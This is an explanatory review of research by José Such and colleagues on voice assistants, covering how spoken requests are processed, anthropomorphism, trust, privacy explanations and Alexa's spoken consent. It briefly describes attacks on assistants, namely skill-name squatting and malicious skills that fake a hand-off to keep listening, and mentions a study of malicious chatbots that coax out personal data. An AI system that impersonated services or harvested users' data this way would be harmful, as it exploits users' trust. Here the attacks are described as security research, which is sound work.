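# José Such and colleagues on trust, anthropomorphism and the ethics of voice assistants

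## Who is José Such, and why does it matter that people treat voice assistants socially?

José Such is a computer scientist who studies the security, privacy and ethics of artificial intelligence, mostly from the user's perspective. Much of this work concerns voice assistants, software that people operate by speech, usually on a smart speaker or a phone, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri. With William Seymour, Xiao Zhan, Mark Coté, Noura Abdi and others, Such has studied what people believe these products do with their words and how far they trust the companies that sell them. The group has also studied what ethical issues arise when a commercial product talks like a person.

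According to *José Miguel Such Aparisi*, his staff profile at INGENIO, Such finished a PhD at the Universitat Politècnica de València in 2011, taught at Lancaster University from 2012 and moved to King's College London in 2016. He became a full professor there in 2021 and founded the King's Cybersecurity Centre, which he directed until 2025. He is now a research professor at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and leads the Human-centred AI Security, Ethics and Privacy (HASP) Lab at INGENIO, a research centre that CSIC and the Universitat Politècnica de València run together. The lab predates his move to Spain, as INGENIO already described him as the lab's founder and head when it announced a talk in 2024.

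At King's College London, Such led Secure AI Assistants, a project with Imperial College London that ran from June 2020 to November 2024 with public funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. King's announced the start of the project in *EPSRC awards £1.5m funding to King's-led Secure AI Assistants research* (2020). Much of the plan was technical work to find out how attackers could misuse assistants and to check that the software behaves as it should. But one strand was about explaining security to ordinary users. According to the university's *Secure AI Assistants (SAIS)* page, this was needed because users' mental models (their own pictures of how a device works and where its data goes) are "highly incomplete", and users do not know how to protect themselves.

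### What happens to one spoken request

Following a single request shows why those pictures are incomplete. Suppose Morgan tells a smart speaker to ask a firm called Pact Coffee for another bag of coffee. In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) wrote this example for an experiment on explanations. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019), a review of security and privacy research, describes the systems behind an order like this.

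The speaker's microphones are on all the time. Morgan's device holds the last five seconds of sound and checks them for the wake word, "Hey Assistant". Edu and colleagues note that only this check takes place inside the device. A phrase that merely sounds like the wake word also starts a recording, and anyone who isn't watching the device may miss it. Edu and colleagues cite a couple whose Amazon Echo smart speaker recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. The wake word also doesn't establish who is speaking. Morgan's son sometimes tries to buy things, and in a real case from the same review, a child ordered about $300 worth of goods on her mother's account.

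Once the device detects the wake word, it records what follows and sends it through the home router to the servers of the vendor, the company that makes and runs the assistant. Software there removes noise and echo, turns the sound into text and works out what the speaker wants. Designers call the action an intent (place an order) and its details slots (coffee, from Pact). Morgan sees none of this. The vendor stores the recording and can use it to personalise the service or improve speech recognition. Edu and colleagues add two practices that owners might not expect, which are that some vendors let employees listen to recordings and that Amazon could keep the transcript of a request after the customer had deleted the audio. Stored requests also make it possible to infer things that nobody said aloud, such as when a person sleeps.

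A 2019 study by Abdi, Kopo Ramokapane and Such found that users' mental models of voice assistants often left out any processing of their voice away from the device. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) cite this finding in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*.

The vendor's software then picks a skill, an add-on function that can carry out the order. Alexa had more than 70,000 skills when Edu and colleagues wrote. The software looks first for one of the vendor's own. If it finds none, it passes the request to a skill by an outside developer (a third party), which typically runs on a server the developer controls. The coffee company receives Morgan's address and card details and has its own rules about what it keeps and for how long.

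A phone's own protections apply to the apps on it, but a skill runs outside the house, so Morgan has to rely on the vendor's vetting, which researchers have managed to evade. The assistant can also open the wrong skill. Alexa seemed to choose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the user's sentence, so someone who said "talk to tutor head for me please" would open a skill named "tutor head for me" instead of the real "tutor head". An attacker could register the longer name on purpose. A malicious skill can also pretend to hand over to another skill and keep collecting what the user says.

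Finally, the developer sends the answer back to the vendor, whose software turns it into a sentence and then into sound. The speaker plays it in the voice Morgan has chosen. This may be the most important step for the later discussion of trust, because Morgan hears one voice with one name, even though several businesses can have a part in the order, each with its own records and interests.

Edu and colleagues described products that matched requests to a set of available functions and gave largely scripted replies. Vendors have since rebuilt them around large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Quintet (2026) reports in *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here's What's Changed* that Alexa+ runs on a new model and is markedly more conversational than the old Alexa. Amazon (2026) says the new Alexa has "hundreds of millions" of users. Google is replacing Google Assistant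 with Gemini for Home and will retire the old assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays in August*. The surveys from 2021 to 2024 covered the earlier products.

### Computers as social actors

People learn to speak by talking with other people, and they keep the same social habits when a machine talks. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues showed that even much simpler machines could trigger those habits. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might soften an opinion when speaking to the person it concerns. Other participants applied gender stereotypes to computers, or favoured a machine that belonged to their "team". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts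 that these effects appeared even in users who denied that computers deserved social treatment.

The finding is called "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA. A social agent here is anything people respond to with the habits they use for other people, whatever they believe it to be. Nass and Youngme Moon later called the mechanism mindlessness, meaning that a cue such as a voice triggers a familiar routine and the person does not consider whether the routine fits.

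Anthropomorphism, a related but slightly different idea, means ascribing human traits, such as friendliness or curiosity, to something that is not human. In everyday talk the word suggests a mistake, such as an Echo owner thinking there is a woman inside the device. Researchers usually mean something weaker. Seymour and Van Kleek stress that people act as if a computer had emotions or a gender without deeply believing that it does. They add that this gives people a way to interpret a machine whose workings they can't see. For example, "She misheard me" is a workable explanation of a failed request, though it leaves out the role of the vendor's servers.

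Vendors encourage people to treat voice assistants socially. Edu and colleagues observe that giving an assistant a name and a gender leads users to personify it. These choices can be specific. In *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*, Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2022) mention a Google engineer who described Google Assistant as "a young woman from Colorado".

It is unclear how far experiments from the 1990s apply to a smart speaker. Seymour and Van Kleek begin by claiming that people are "unable to engage rationally with voice interfaces", which is more than those experiments established. A few pages later they write, more carefully, that people "sometimes" apply social rules to computers. The effect can also fade. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the work and found that people no longer treated an ordinary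 desktop machine socially. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) attributes this to growing familiarity with technology, which means that people now need stronger cues than a bare text box before they respond socially.

A voice with a name is a far stronger social cue than a text box, and Seymour and Van Kleek point to a later replication with voice assistants. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) also treats the core assumption as sound, except possibly for desktop computers. So people probably do treat Alexa socially. But if familiarity weakened the effect for desktop computers, it could do the same for smart speakers. Newer assistants converse much more freely, which could strengthen the effect instead.

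People's social response to voice assistants matters because it may affect what they disclose and how they judge the assistant. Seymour and Such cite earlier research that links humanlike design to people disclosing more about themselves and feeling better about their information being shared. They also cite studies in which people were satisfied with exchanges where the assistant had failed at its task. What people disclose goes to a company, and Seymour and Such point out that several of the big vendors are also leaders in advertising and online shopping, so their profits and their customers' privacy can conflict.

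### Trust, and whether anyone has earned it

Trust, broadly, is willingness to rely on the assistant or its vendor. Seymour and Such borrow a definition from research on online commerce, in which trusting somebody means believing that they will do what you expect of them and will not exploit your weaknesses. They divide trust into competence, benevolence and integrity. Morgan may be quite sure that the speaker will order the right coffee (competence), but doubt that the vendor cares about its customers' interests when it stores their recordings (benevolence) or that it will keep its word about what it does with them (integrity).

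Seymour and Van Kleek used a different definition of trust, taken from research on software that helps people make decisions. They defined it as how confident a user is in the system's recommendations and actions, and how willing the user is to act on them. The sample statements from their questionnaire are mostly about competence, such as that Alexa responds the same way under the same conditions and that its information is as good as a professional's. They asked separately about trust in Amazon or Google as companies. A high trust score in the 2021 survey therefore shows that someone finds Alexa dependable, not that they believe Alexa or Amazon means well.

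Trust is an attitude of the user, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the device and its vendor, so questionnaires given to users can't measure it. Users can partly check competence by seeing whether the assistant does what they ask, such as ordering coffee. They have almost no way to check benevolence and integrity, because the relevant conduct takes place on servers they never see. Another person's tone and manner offer at least some hint of their intentions, but the vendor chose the voice assistant's, so a warm voice is no evidence of what happens to the recording.

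### Who wrote what

Seymour is the first author of several of the main papers on these questions, but not all of them came from Such's group. Seymour and Van Kleek did the 2021 relationship survey at the University of Oxford, without Such, though a footnote in the published paper gives Seymour's new address at King's. Seymour took a doctorate at Oxford and came to King's as a postdoctoral researcher, according to King's College London's *Dr William Seymour* page, and is now a lecturer there. Seymour's papers with Such came after the move. HASP Lab describes Seymour's part in the Secure AI Assistants project as work on ways to explain what assistants do about privacy and security.

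More recently, the group has studied chatbots built on large language models. HASP Lab's *AI Privacy and Security* page lists a 2025 paper by Zhan, Juan-Carlos Carrillo, Seymour and Such on malicious chatbots that get users to reveal personal information.

| Year | Authors | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Abdi, Ramokapane and Such | How do users think assistants handle their data? | Interviews with users |
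| 2020 | Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil | Where are assistants open to attack or loss of privacy? | Systematic literature review |
| 2021 | Seymour and Van Kleek (Oxford, without Such) | Do relationships with assistants resemble human ones, and do they go with trust and anthropomorphism? | Survey of 500 owners in the UK |
| 2023 | Seymour and Such | How do outside companies and different explanations change people's views of an assistant? | Survey experiment, 1,290 owners in the UK |
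| 2023 | Seymour, Zhan, Coté and Such | Which ethical concerns have researchers studied, and with which participants? | Systematic review of 117 papers |
| 2025 | Zhan, Carrillo, Seymour and Such | Can a malicious chatbot get people to reveal personal information? | Experiment with chatbots |

The years are those of formal publication; both literature reviews had circulated as preprints the year before.

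## Do people form relationships with voice assistants, and do they trust humanlike ones more?

Seymour and Van Kleek's 2021 survey found that people who feel closer to Alexa also tend to trust it more and describe it in more human terms. It is much less clear whether closeness to Alexa grows over time, as it does between people, or whether making an assistant more humanlike makes people trust it more.

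### Measuring closeness to Alexa

The main analysis covers the 328 Alexa owners among the 500 participants. Each rated 60 items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Fifteen items measured trust, mostly in Alexa's competence. Thirty measured how well a given trait described Alexa. Twenty of these were human traits, such as "curious" or "humble", and ten were machine traits, such as "mechanical". The last fifteen items measured closeness.

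The closeness items come from communication scholar Mark Knapp's "staircase model" of human relationships. Two people climb five steps as they grow closer, from initiating to bonding, and go down another five as they part, from differentiating to terminating. People communicate differently at each step. Welch and Rubin later turned the model into a questionnaire about behaviour, because they thought measuring behaviour gave more repeatable results than measuring emotions. For example, how much people tell each other is a partial measure of how intimate they are.

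Seymour and Van Kleek took the questions about growing closer and rewrote them for Alexa. They replaced "he" and "she" with "Alexa" to avoid encouraging people to think of Alexa as a person, and changed statements about what "we" do into statements about what "I" do. Two pilot groups of 20 people then marked the questions that made no sense for a voice assistant, such as those about exchanging physical tokens of affection. The researchers dropped any question that more than 75% had marked. The remaining 15 include "I'd like to get to know Alexa better" and "If Alexa were a person, I think we'd get on with each other".

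These changes were sensible, but they affect what a high score means. Knapp's model describes something two people do together, whereas the new questionnaire measures one person's attitude to a product. The 75% cut-off was also lenient, since a question that 70% of the pilot group thought was nonsense could stay.

The correlation was 0.579 between trust and closeness, 0.403 between closeness and human traits, and 0.306 between trust and human traits, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, about 34%, 16% and 9% respectively. Knowing only how human each owner thought Alexa was would therefore account for about 9% of the differences in how much they trusted it.

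Even that 9% mostly overlaps with closeness. Owners who see Alexa as more human tend to feel closer to it, and owners who feel closer trust it more. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates what is left of the link between trust and human traits among owners with the same closeness score:

(0.306 − 0.579 × 0.403) / √((1 − 0.579²) × (1 − 0.403²)) ≈ 0.10

This is a new calculation from the published correlations, not one of Seymour and Van Kleek's results. With 328 owners, a link of 0.10 is too weak to meet their threshold for statistical significance.

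Owners who felt closer to Alexa rated it as less machine-like (−0.284), and machine traits had almost no link with trust (−0.039). This is evidence against the explanation that the scores rise together because some people agree with whatever a questionnaire says. But some people may simply like Alexa and answer every flattering question generously. Seymour and Van Kleek also suspect that an underlying factor raises all three scores, though they don't know what it is.

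The survey's smaller group of Google Assistant users showed a similar link between trust and closeness (0.529). Their trust was not significantly linked with human traits (0.199), though Seymour and Van Kleek expect that a larger sample would show a significant link. Their trust was significantly linked with machine traits (0.240), so some people may trust an assistant more when it seems like a machine.

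### Does closeness develop?

Seymour and Van Kleek call what they measured "relationship development", which suggests change over time, but they surveyed each owner only once. Their best check for change was how long people had owned the device. Length of ownership barely correlated with closeness to Alexa (0.062) or with trust (−0.006), though long-standing owners should have felt closer if closeness grew with use. The weak correlation with closeness is more striking because people who dislike Alexa presumably stop using it, which should make long-standing owners look closer even if nobody's feelings changed. Closeness could still grow in the first few weeks and then level off, which this survey couldn't detect.

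How people got the device mattered more. Those who bought their Echo themselves felt closer to Alexa (0.278) and trusted it more (0.229) than those who got it as a gift or lived with the buyer. This difference could arise without any relationship developing, since people who like the idea of talking to Alexa are more likely to buy one.

Seymour and Van Kleek had expected trust to grow with ownership, but it didn't. They suggest that trust in Alexa might be trust in Amazon, which customers had built up over years of shopping there. Or Alexa may be pleasant to deal with from the first day, so that a friendly response to a failed request makes up for the failure. They didn't test either explanation.

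Answers to individual questions suggest that the relationship is fairly shallow. The average for "I feel guilty when asking too much of Alexa" was 1.90 out of 7, or roughly "disagree". Guilt would have meant that owners felt they owed Alexa something. Seymour and Van Kleek treat this as one of a few questions that clearly didn't suit a voice assistant. They contrast it with the question about getting on with Alexa if it were a person, which averaged 4.29, just above neutral. But owners had to imagine Alexa as a person to answer that question, so agreeing doesn't show that they treat it as one.

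The authors concluded that it makes sense to study relationships with voice assistants in similar ways to relationships between people, but admitted that they don't know whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in both cases. The 15 answers were consistent with each other, but this shows only that they measure one thing, which could be general fondness. Asking the same questions of people who own a device that doesn't talk, such as a coffee machine, would help. If they scored just as high, it would be hard to justify calling what the questionnaire measures a "relationship".

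Seymour and Van Kleek also acknowledge that their survey can't show what causes what. This matters because they warn that vendors could use social design to manipulate people, which would require design to change how people feel and act.

### Trust in an imagined health assistant

In *Healthcare Voice AI Assistants*, Zhan, Abdi, Seymour and Such (2024) studied trust in a setting where mistakes could do more harm. They asked 300 voice assistant users to imagine an assistant at home that does much of a family doctor's job, such as diagnosing symptoms, planning treatment and explaining blood tests. Participants rated it on 12 factors that might affect trust. The study measured trust as the belief that the assistant would be truthful, honest, sincere and interested in their well-being, which covers benevolence and integrity but not competence.

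Anthropomorphism correlated strongly with trust (0.682). People who expected the assistant to feel like a real person also tended to expect it to be honest. But when Zhan and colleagues put all 12 factors into one model, the coefficient for anthropomorphism was only 0.076, compared with 0.277 for usefulness and −0.173 for privacy risk.

They used a structural equation model, which combines a person's answers to related questions into one score for each factor. It then estimates a "path" from each factor to trust, which is the difference that factor makes when all the others stay the same. Suppose Morgan and a neighbour give the same ratings on 11 factors, but Morgan's score for usefulness is one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between two people). The model predicts that Morgan's trust will be 0.277 standard deviations higher. If the one-standard-deviation difference is instead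 in how humanlike they expect the assistant to be, the predicted gap in trust is only 0.076.

Both figures can be right, because people who imagined a more humanlike assistant also expected it to be more useful and more accurate, and worried less about privacy. Multiplying each factor's correlation with anthropomorphism by its path to trust gives that factor's share of the 0.682. The last column is a new calculation from the figures Zhan and colleagues published.

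| Factor | Correlation with anthropomorphism | Path to trust | Share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism itself | 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Usefulness | 0.653 | 0.277 | 0.181 |
| Privacy risk | −0.549 | −0.173 | 0.095 |
| Credibility of its information | 0.574 | 0.159 | 0.091 |
| Security risk | −0.553 | −0.138 | 0.076 |
| Openness to new technology | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Quality compared with a doctor | 0.488 | 0.107 | 0.052 |
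| Five other factors | | | 0.049 |
| Total | | | 0.682 |

The other factors therefore account for almost nine-tenths of the link. If a humanlike manner makes people think that an assistant is useful and safe, then anthropomorphism matters a lot, and 0.076 understates its effect because the model holds those beliefs fixed. But if people who are keen on health assistants expect them to be good in every way, then 0.076 is closer to the truth. I think the second explanation probably accounts for more of the link, because everyone read the same description, so the ratings differed because of differences between participants and not because some saw a more humanlike design.

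When Zhan and colleagues asked participants what would make an assistant trustworthy, about a quarter mentioned natural conversation or humanlike qualities. Four people wanted it to show the empathy of a doctor giving bad news. About 2% said they had faced discrimination in healthcare, and one of them hoped instead that an assistant would "focus only on the facts".

Pitardi and Marriott (2021), in *Alexa, she's not human but…*, fitted a similar model to answers from 466 UK users of ordinary voice assistants. The path coefficient to trust was 0.140 for the sense of dealing with a real person, 0.323 for ease of use, and 0.540 for seeing the assistant as intelligent and competent. They conclude that social qualities drive trust, but they count competence as a social quality, and they had dropped their question about warmth before the final analysis. Their results resemble those of Zhan and colleagues,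 in that seeming human had a small effect of its own and seeming capable had a larger one.

Privacy had no effect on trust in the study of ordinary assistants (−0.004), but it mattered more in Zhan and colleagues' study. They suggest this is because health information is so sensitive.

### Changing the design

Surveys like these can't show whether a more humanlike design would raise trust, but experiments can. Some researchers expect a large effect. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), information systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt argues from a review of earlier research that the more lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate what the system can do. She wants users to have "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's abilities.

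Two recent experiments give this view little support. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues had 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses. Participants then heard advice that they believed came from an AI, and chose again. Half of the advice was in a humanlike voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half was in a flat, mechanical one.

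Participants rated the humanlike voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent, and the voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their diagnosis. They changed it 45.7% of the time when the advice contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. So people may say they trust a humanlike voice more without relying on it more. The result is tentative, because participants found both voices fairly artificial and the estimated difference between the voices' effects on diagnoses was very imprecise.

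Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, for *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). Participants chatted by text with one of four versions of a chatbot, mostly about everyday things like food. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally and warmly, varied its response times and asked follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot icon and kept to the facts. Participants then played a game with real rewards, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

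People found the first version more humanlike and wrote more messages to it, but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this is because people thought the humanlike version was no more competent and no closer to their own goals. This fits the two survey models, in which usefulness and competence mattered most.

The experiment is better evidence against a large effect on trust than against a small one. The humanlike design raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.386 on a five-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the 2021 correlation of 0.306 were entirely causal, this increase would raise trust by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues aimed to rule out effects of a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

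The effect also seemed to depend on the country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in a humanlike chatbot, and Japanese participants less trust in one of the humanlike versions. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these differences could be due to chance. The authors also point out that a voice might have a stronger effect than text.

### Trusting Alexa but not Amazon

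Seymour and Van Kleek argue that it would be rational to trust an assistant and its vendor equally. Trusting Alexa but not Amazon "would make little sense", they write, because what people say to Alexa goes to Amazon. By contrast, they say, you can trust a particular police officer without trusting the police. They call it promising that trust in Alexa correlated with trust in Amazon at 0.483. The correlation for Google Assistant and Google was 0.388.

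The argument is convincing for personal data but weaker for competence, since someone can rely on Alexa to order the right coffee and still distrust Amazon with the recording. Seymour and Van Kleek's trust questions were mostly about competence, so they don't really test the argument. A correlation between trust in Alexa and trust in Amazon also doesn't show that people trust both equally, because it would be perfect even if every owner rated Alexa two points higher.

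Interviews suggest that some people separate Alexa from Amazon. For their Oxford study "It's Not Her Fault", described in *She's not listening they are* (2023), Hertog and Fetterolf interviewed 16 Alexa users in the US in their twenties and thirties. All were concerned about their data, and many were certain that Amazon was collecting it. They tended to call Alexa "she" when they praised it and "it" when they connected it with Amazon. One participant, quoted in Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* (2022), said, "we hate Jeff Bezos, but we separate Alexa from Jeff Bezos."

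Participants also coped with their distrust in other ways. Many felt that companies would get their data whatever they did. Some kept Alexa out of certain rooms or switched it off during private conversations. But Oxford Internet Institute's *It's Not Her Fault* (2022), a summary of a talk on the study, describes such steps as "inconsistent, often futile".

Pitardi and Marriott heard similar things when they interviewed 12 users. One said that Google, not the Google Home speaker, collected his data. The participants in the health study also seem to have distinguished between the product and the company behind it. Almost two-thirds of them used Alexa, but when Zhan and colleagues asked whom they would trust to make a health assistant, the National Health Service came first and Amazon last, behind Google and Apple.

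These findings are compatible with the 2021 survey. A correlation of 0.483 means that trust in Alexa and trust in Amazon share only about 23% of their variation, so many people could trust one and not the other. But interviews with 16 people can't show how common this is, or whether thinking of Alexa as "she" makes it possible. If people humanised Alexa mainly to cope with distrust of Amazon, those who distrusted Amazon most should have given Alexa the highest scores for human traits. Seymour and Van Kleek found instead that people who trusted Amazon more tended to see Alexa as more human, with a correlation of 0.333.

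## Do explanations and spoken consent give users real understanding and control?

Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, interviewed 17 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers and found large gaps in their understanding of how the speakers work. Ten of the 13 who used built-in functions such as weather updates thought the speaker produced the answer itself, and ten of the 11 who used skills by outside developers did not mention the developer when describing what happens to a request.

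Such and his co-authors have studied whether better explanations might fill these gaps, and whether asking permission before a skill gets personal data might give people some control. Explanations changed how worried people were, but the evidence that privacy explanations reassure people is weaker than the published summary suggests. Alexa's spoken permission requests leave out things people need to know, such as how to withdraw permission later.

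### Explaining Morgan's coffee order

For *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such collected 1,314 responses from UK owners of voice assistants and analysed 1,290. Each participant read one of 24 descriptions of an imaginary assistant. The assistant worked entirely offline in a third of the descriptions, used the vendor's online services in another third, and used both those services and skills by outside developers in the rest.

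Every description covered the basic steps, such as how the assistant matches key words in a request to a command. Seymour and Such added information about trust, privacy or security in every possible combination, making eight versions including the plain one. For the coffee order, the trust text covered accidental recordings, lost internet connections and wrongly opened skills, while the privacy text covered the data the vendor and the coffee company keep. The security text covered purchases by Morgan's son and fraudulent skills that copy another skill's name.

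Participants then rated eight statements about the assistant on a seven-point scale, which Seymour and Such scored so that higher numbers meant more concern.

Compared with the offline assistant, one that used the vendor's online services raised concern about competence by 0.50 points and about the likelihood of a privacy breach by 0.53. Involving outside developers as well added little to either figure, but it did increase concern about the likelihood of burglary or fraud, which was 0.56 points above the offline level with the vendor's services alone and 0.83 above it with both. So people seem to care who is involved once they read about it, even though most of those interviewed in 2019 didn't think of the developer unprompted.

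### Did the privacy text reassure anyone?

People who read the trust explanation were 0.81 points more concerned about competence than people who read the privacy explanation. Seymour and Such conclude from this and similar results that trust explanations made concerns about trust worse, while privacy explanations eased concerns about privacy. But this gap doesn't show which explanation changed people's concerns, or in which direction, because that requires comparing each one with the plain description.

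Seymour and Such published only the statistically significant differences, but for competence these are enough to work out the rest. For example, people who read both the trust and security texts scored 0.85 higher than those who read the privacy text, and 0.53 higher than those who read the plain description. So the plain description scored 0.85 − 0.53 = 0.32 higher than the privacy text. Repeating this new calculation with the other published differences gives the relative positions of all eight versions.

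| Text added to the plain description | Concern about competence, compared with the plain description |
|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.32 |
| Privacy and security | −0.01 |
| None | 0 |
| Security | +0.34 |
| Trust, privacy and security | +0.35 |
| Trust | +0.49 |
| Trust and privacy | +0.52 |
| Trust and security | +0.53 |

Only the figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. About three-fifths of the 0.81 gap comes from the trust text raising concern, and the rest from the privacy text lowering it.

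Four pairs of descriptions differ only in whether they include the trust text. Adding it raised concern in all four pairs, by an average of 0.47. Seymour and Such write that adding it to almost any explanation had a significant effect. That claim is too strong, because only one of the four increases was significant by itself. But the average is based on all 1,290 participants, so the effect is probably real.

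People who read the trust text became less confident that the assistant would work, which is also a sensible response, since the text listed ways in which the assistant fails. The label "trust explanation" somewhat obscures that content. A text about how often the assistant gets things right might have had the opposite effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

The claim about privacy is harder to support. People who read only the privacy text were less concerned about the likelihood of a privacy breach than those who read the trust text (by 0.66 points) or the security text (by 0.61). But the privacy text did not differ significantly from the plain description on any question. The gaps could therefore exist only because reading about accidental recordings and fraud worried people. The privacy text could still have had a modest reassuring effect, since differences between explanations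 had to reach about half a point to count as significant.

Later papers from the group have repeated the stronger reading. Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, take the result to mean that privacy concerns often come from uncertainty rather than from particular disclosures. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

None of the explanations significantly changed trust in the vendor's benevolence or integrity. This is unsurprising, because the descriptions didn't name a vendor and the trust text was about competence. Seymour and Such acknowledge the problem. They suspect people answered with their own vendor in mind, which would fit the view that trust in an assistant and trust in its vendor should match.

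Oddly, people who seemed more worried on the other questions tended to seem less worried on the benevolence question. Seymour and Such suggest that the question's mention of companies may have changed how people answered. Scoring the answers backwards would also produce this pattern, but it wouldn't affect the finding that explanations made no difference.

### What people passed on

Participants also had to explain the assistant in their own words, as if to a friend or relative. Seymour and Such analysed 400 of these accounts. Most people could explain wake words, many mentioned recording, and very few got anything wrong. Some used "algorithm" as a catch-all term for the steps in between.

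Nobody mentioned that a skill might imitate another skill's name, though about 67 of the 400 had just read about it. Seymour and Such think people tended to leave out ideas that were new to them. People could reread the description, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the omission. They may not have understood the risk, or may not have thought it worth telling a friend.

Several people said they would hesitate to use the assistant, although it worked much like the ones they already owned. This suggests that people can own a voice assistant for years without considering its ordinary faults, and that a short description is enough to make them think about those faults.

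Some participants described how the assistant matches key words to commands, but this more mechanical account did not noticeably change how much they anthropomorphised it. This is weak evidence on whether understanding how an assistant works can reduce social responses to it, because everyone had read about the key words, leaving no comparison group, and Seymour and Such had deliberately avoided giving the assistant a human name.

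### Should explanations reassure people?

Seymour and Such ask how much explanations should reassure users and how much they should describe the technology's drawbacks. They see a use for both. An assistant could point out a risk when it becomes relevant and tell people about protections they don't know they have, such as the option to delete recordings.

Seymour and Such also argue that explaining privacy risks is worthwhile if it makes people less concerned. But less concern is only an improvement if people were too concerned before, and the experiment didn't measure whether their concern matched the risk. Seymour and Such suggest that the facts may have been less alarming than participants expected, which would justify their lower concern. They also suggest that people may have felt better just because somebody seemed to have considered the risks. An explanation that works this way could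 reassure people about a dangerous product as easily as a safe one.

Their practical advice depends on how familiar a risk is. A quick reminder may be enough for risks people already partly understand, such as those of linking an account to a skill. For unfamiliar risks, such as skills with copied names, they suggest analogies, backed up by longer explanations on a screen. They propose comparing the parts of a spoken request to building blocks, or purchases inside a skill to buying a used car.

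Such and his colleagues want explanations to come with something the user can do. Before Morgan's data goes to an outside developer, for example, the assistant could offer to handle the request offline and explain what would work less well. Warnings that people can't act on tend to leave them resigned, so Seymour and Such think manufacturers should deal with accidental recordings and misheard orders by improving the product. Until then, a phone confirmation would at least let Morgan check the order.

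Morgan might also want to ask what the assistant has already done with their data. Huynh and colleagues added this function to Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant. Their software logs each skill's activity, so the assistant can tell users which services received their personal data when they ask. Huynh and colleagues conclude that commercial products lack this function because of a business decision, not a technical limit. This is convincing for data that passes through Amazon's own systems, but Huynh and colleagues accept that Amazon can't force outside developers to log what happens on their own servers.

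Such information won't always reassure people. In *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed 35 people reports of what their own smart home devices were sending, and gave simulated reports to another 132. In both groups, people were more satisfied when the devices' behaviour matched their expectations. Among those with simulated reports, concern about data collection was the main predictor of willingness to block a device's communications. If concern helps people protect themselves, an explanation that only soothes them could do harm. But Khatun and colleagues measured what people said they would block, not what they actually blocked.

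Such's group has since moved closer to this view. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used Copilot, a chatbot built into Microsoft's web browser, to look up information and plan a trip. Many took citations as proof that an answer was right and didn't open them. One participant who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme did open a citation, which led to "Sage and Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress. The researchers argue that designers should focus on helping users recognise when a system is wrong instead of on making them trust it.

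### Saying "I approve" to Alexa

Skills sometimes need personal data that Amazon holds, such as a phone number. Users originally had to open the Alexa phone app to grant access. In 2021 Amazon introduced "voice-forward consent", which lets a skill request access during a conversation.

Amazon's *Use Voice-Forward Consent in Your Alexa Skill*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a taxi skill called Ride Hailer. A user named Morgan opens the skill and asks for a car. Ride Hailer replies that it needs Morgan's name, location and mobile number to find a ride. It then hands the conversation to a consent skill run by Amazon, which asks Morgan for permission and offers two answers, "I approve" or "no". If Morgan approves, Alexa may ask for a PIN or a one-time password. Ride Hailer then resumes the conversation and quotes a fare of $15. Alexa saves the permission and doesn't ask next time.

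*Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) argues that spoken consent undermines informed consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The argument draws on the law and earlier research, and the researchers didn't observe anyone using spoken consent.

Alexa waits eight seconds for an answer. Silence doesn't count as approval, since Amazon's *Voice-Forward Consent API Reference* lists "not answered" as a separate outcome. Seymour, Coté and Such made an earlier version of the argument in *Consent on the Fly* (2022). They accept that the time limit doesn't normally end the conversation, but they think it trains people to answer quickly.

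The pressure probably comes more from the timing of Alexa's request. Morgan has already opened the skill and given a destination, and would most likely have to start again elsewhere after refusing. Research on smartphones suggests that people grant more permissions when an app asks in the middle of a task, especially if it gives no good reason. Skill developers benefit from this, and Amazon shows them what percentage of requests users grant.

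Morgan also has little information. The exchange takes about 20 seconds, but it includes nothing about who developed Ride Hailer or how to withdraw permission. When Seymour, Coté and Such wrote their paper, users couldn't withdraw permission by voice.

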